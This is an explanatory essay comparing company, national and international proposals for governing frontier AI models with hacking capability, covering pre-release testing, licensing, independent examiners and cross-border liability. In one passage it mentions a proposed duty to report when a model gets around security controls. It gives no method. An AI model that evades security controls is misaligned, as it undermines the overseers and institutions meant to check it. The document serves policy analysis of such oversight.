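OpenAI's plan for cyber defence, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (21 October 2026), would have governments set security requirements for developers, the companies that host or sell their models, and users. Public institutions would evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. The evidence would therefore come from tests and from investigations of incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI presents as a reason for stronger standards across the industry.

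The plan builds on a June framework that Khan (2026) examined line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under that framework, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the company could release the model anyway. CAISI would also develop its tests with the companies whose models it tested. A company would have little need to appeal, since it would still make the final decision. The public would have more reason to want one, for example if a company removed too much from its safety report, but Khan found that OpenAI had not said who would settle such disputes.

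By September OpenAI was asking for more, including prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls and mandatory pre-deployment tests of whether a model behaves as intended, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc adds that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and that these requirements would be easier for a rich company to meet.

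Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give the government more power, letting it block or deter releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines linked to a company's worldwide revenue. In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can carry passengers. Under the proposal, independent evaluators would publish reviews of each developer's tests and risk reports. The proposal also calls for safeguards against misuse of the power to block releases. Under ordinary US administrative law, a company could ask a court to review the government's decision.

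These rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The limits protect small companies from heavy costs, but a small company that downloaded a powerful model and trained it further for hacking might not be covered.

Anthropic suggested an independent body for projects like Glasswing that would bring together government and industry. The body could decide who gets access, based on evidence about which software matters most and which applicants can keep their accounts secure. Anthropic did not say who would appoint the body or where a rejected applicant could appeal. The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process has some of these rules, including a written list of factors to consider and a right of appeal for agencies, but it has no members from outside government.

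*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is a US proposal modelled on the control of nuclear materials and dangerous germs. Government agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, much as federal inspectors work inside nuclear power plants. Examiners present during development might have noticed the test accidents much sooner than the companies did.

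Licensing could go further and require permission before training. *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed licences for frontier developers in 2023. A regulator could not test a model before it is trained, so it would have to rely on the training plan, results from smaller models and the developer's security. This assessment would be easier for a model trained specifically to hack than for one whose hacking ability is a by-product. But a licence requirement limited to deliberate hacking training would cover GPT-6 Cyber and not Astra, which is nearly as capable.

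Other proposals are international. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies deploy their models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours giving governments the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Under either proposal, member states would decide. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but that would not show whether someone was using them to teach a model to hack. A state could probably dispute a finding, while a company or a hospital would have to persuade its government to do so.

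### Company, state or international control

Companies know the most about their models and can act the fastest. Anthropic did not need a new law to withhold Mythos Preview in April, and it can close an account in minutes. Legislation is much slower. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyberattacks, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. But a company's knowledge is incomplete, as Brockman's admission shows, and companies lack the classified intelligence that governments have about attackers.

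A government can gain technical knowledge by hiring experts and requiring access to models. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. A company's conflict of interest is harder to remove. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's fears may be sincere but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thought it was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown for everyone could help the leader stay ahead.

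Governments have conflicts of interest too, as the dispute over military access shows. They also want to keep exploits for spying. Therefore, an agency that uses a capability should not be the only one judging whether a company may have it.

The main argument for state control is that an elected legislature has a right to make decisions about the pace of AI that a chief executive does not. OpenAI itself wrote, in a passage Khan quotes, that these decisions should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". But Congress had not passed a law for reviewing frontier models when the administration suspended Fable 5, so the order's democratic basis was weaker than it might seem. Khan adds that lawmakers who merely approve a company's proposal are not really deciding, and that they need expertise of their own.

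Control by either companies or governments can concentrate power. A company that controls the best hacking model can choose which businesses get the best protection. A government that must approve every model can reward friendly developers and punish critics. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition helps prevent this. However, if more companies build a dangerous capability, there are more copies to steal or misuse. Publishing the approval criteria and letting developers appeal to a court would limit a government's power without adding copies.

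People abroad have the weakest position under both arrangements. The table shows the costs and benefits of an imaginary hacking model, in billions of dollars. The company pays for $2 billion of the harm it causes, and its profit stays in its home country.

| Who is counting | Profit | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 10 | 0 | −2 | +8 |
| Home country, including the company | 10 | 3 | −6 | +7 |
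| Other countries | 0 | 3 | −14 | −11 |
| Whole world | 10 | 6 | −20 | −4 |

Even if the company and its government were honest and knew all the figures, the company would build this model, the government would approve it, and the world would be worse off. Stricter national regulation does not solve this problem if the regulator considers only its own citizens. Making the company pay for more of the harm could solve it, because the company would lose money once its share exceeded $10 billion, half the total harm. But foreign victims would need a practical way to claim compensation.

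The main argument for an international body is that it could take everyone's losses into account. But it would need the cooperation of China, whose companies can release similar models, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. The major powers might not join without a veto, but if each had one, the body might never refuse a project that one of them wanted.

Governments could begin with liability, which does not require them to agree on what anyone may build. The space treaty that would make a country pay for a failed asteroid deflection does not require the victim to prove carelessness. No comparable treaty covers AI. If one did, Australia could have sought compensation from the developer's home government for the breach of its healthcare website, even if that government had approved the test.
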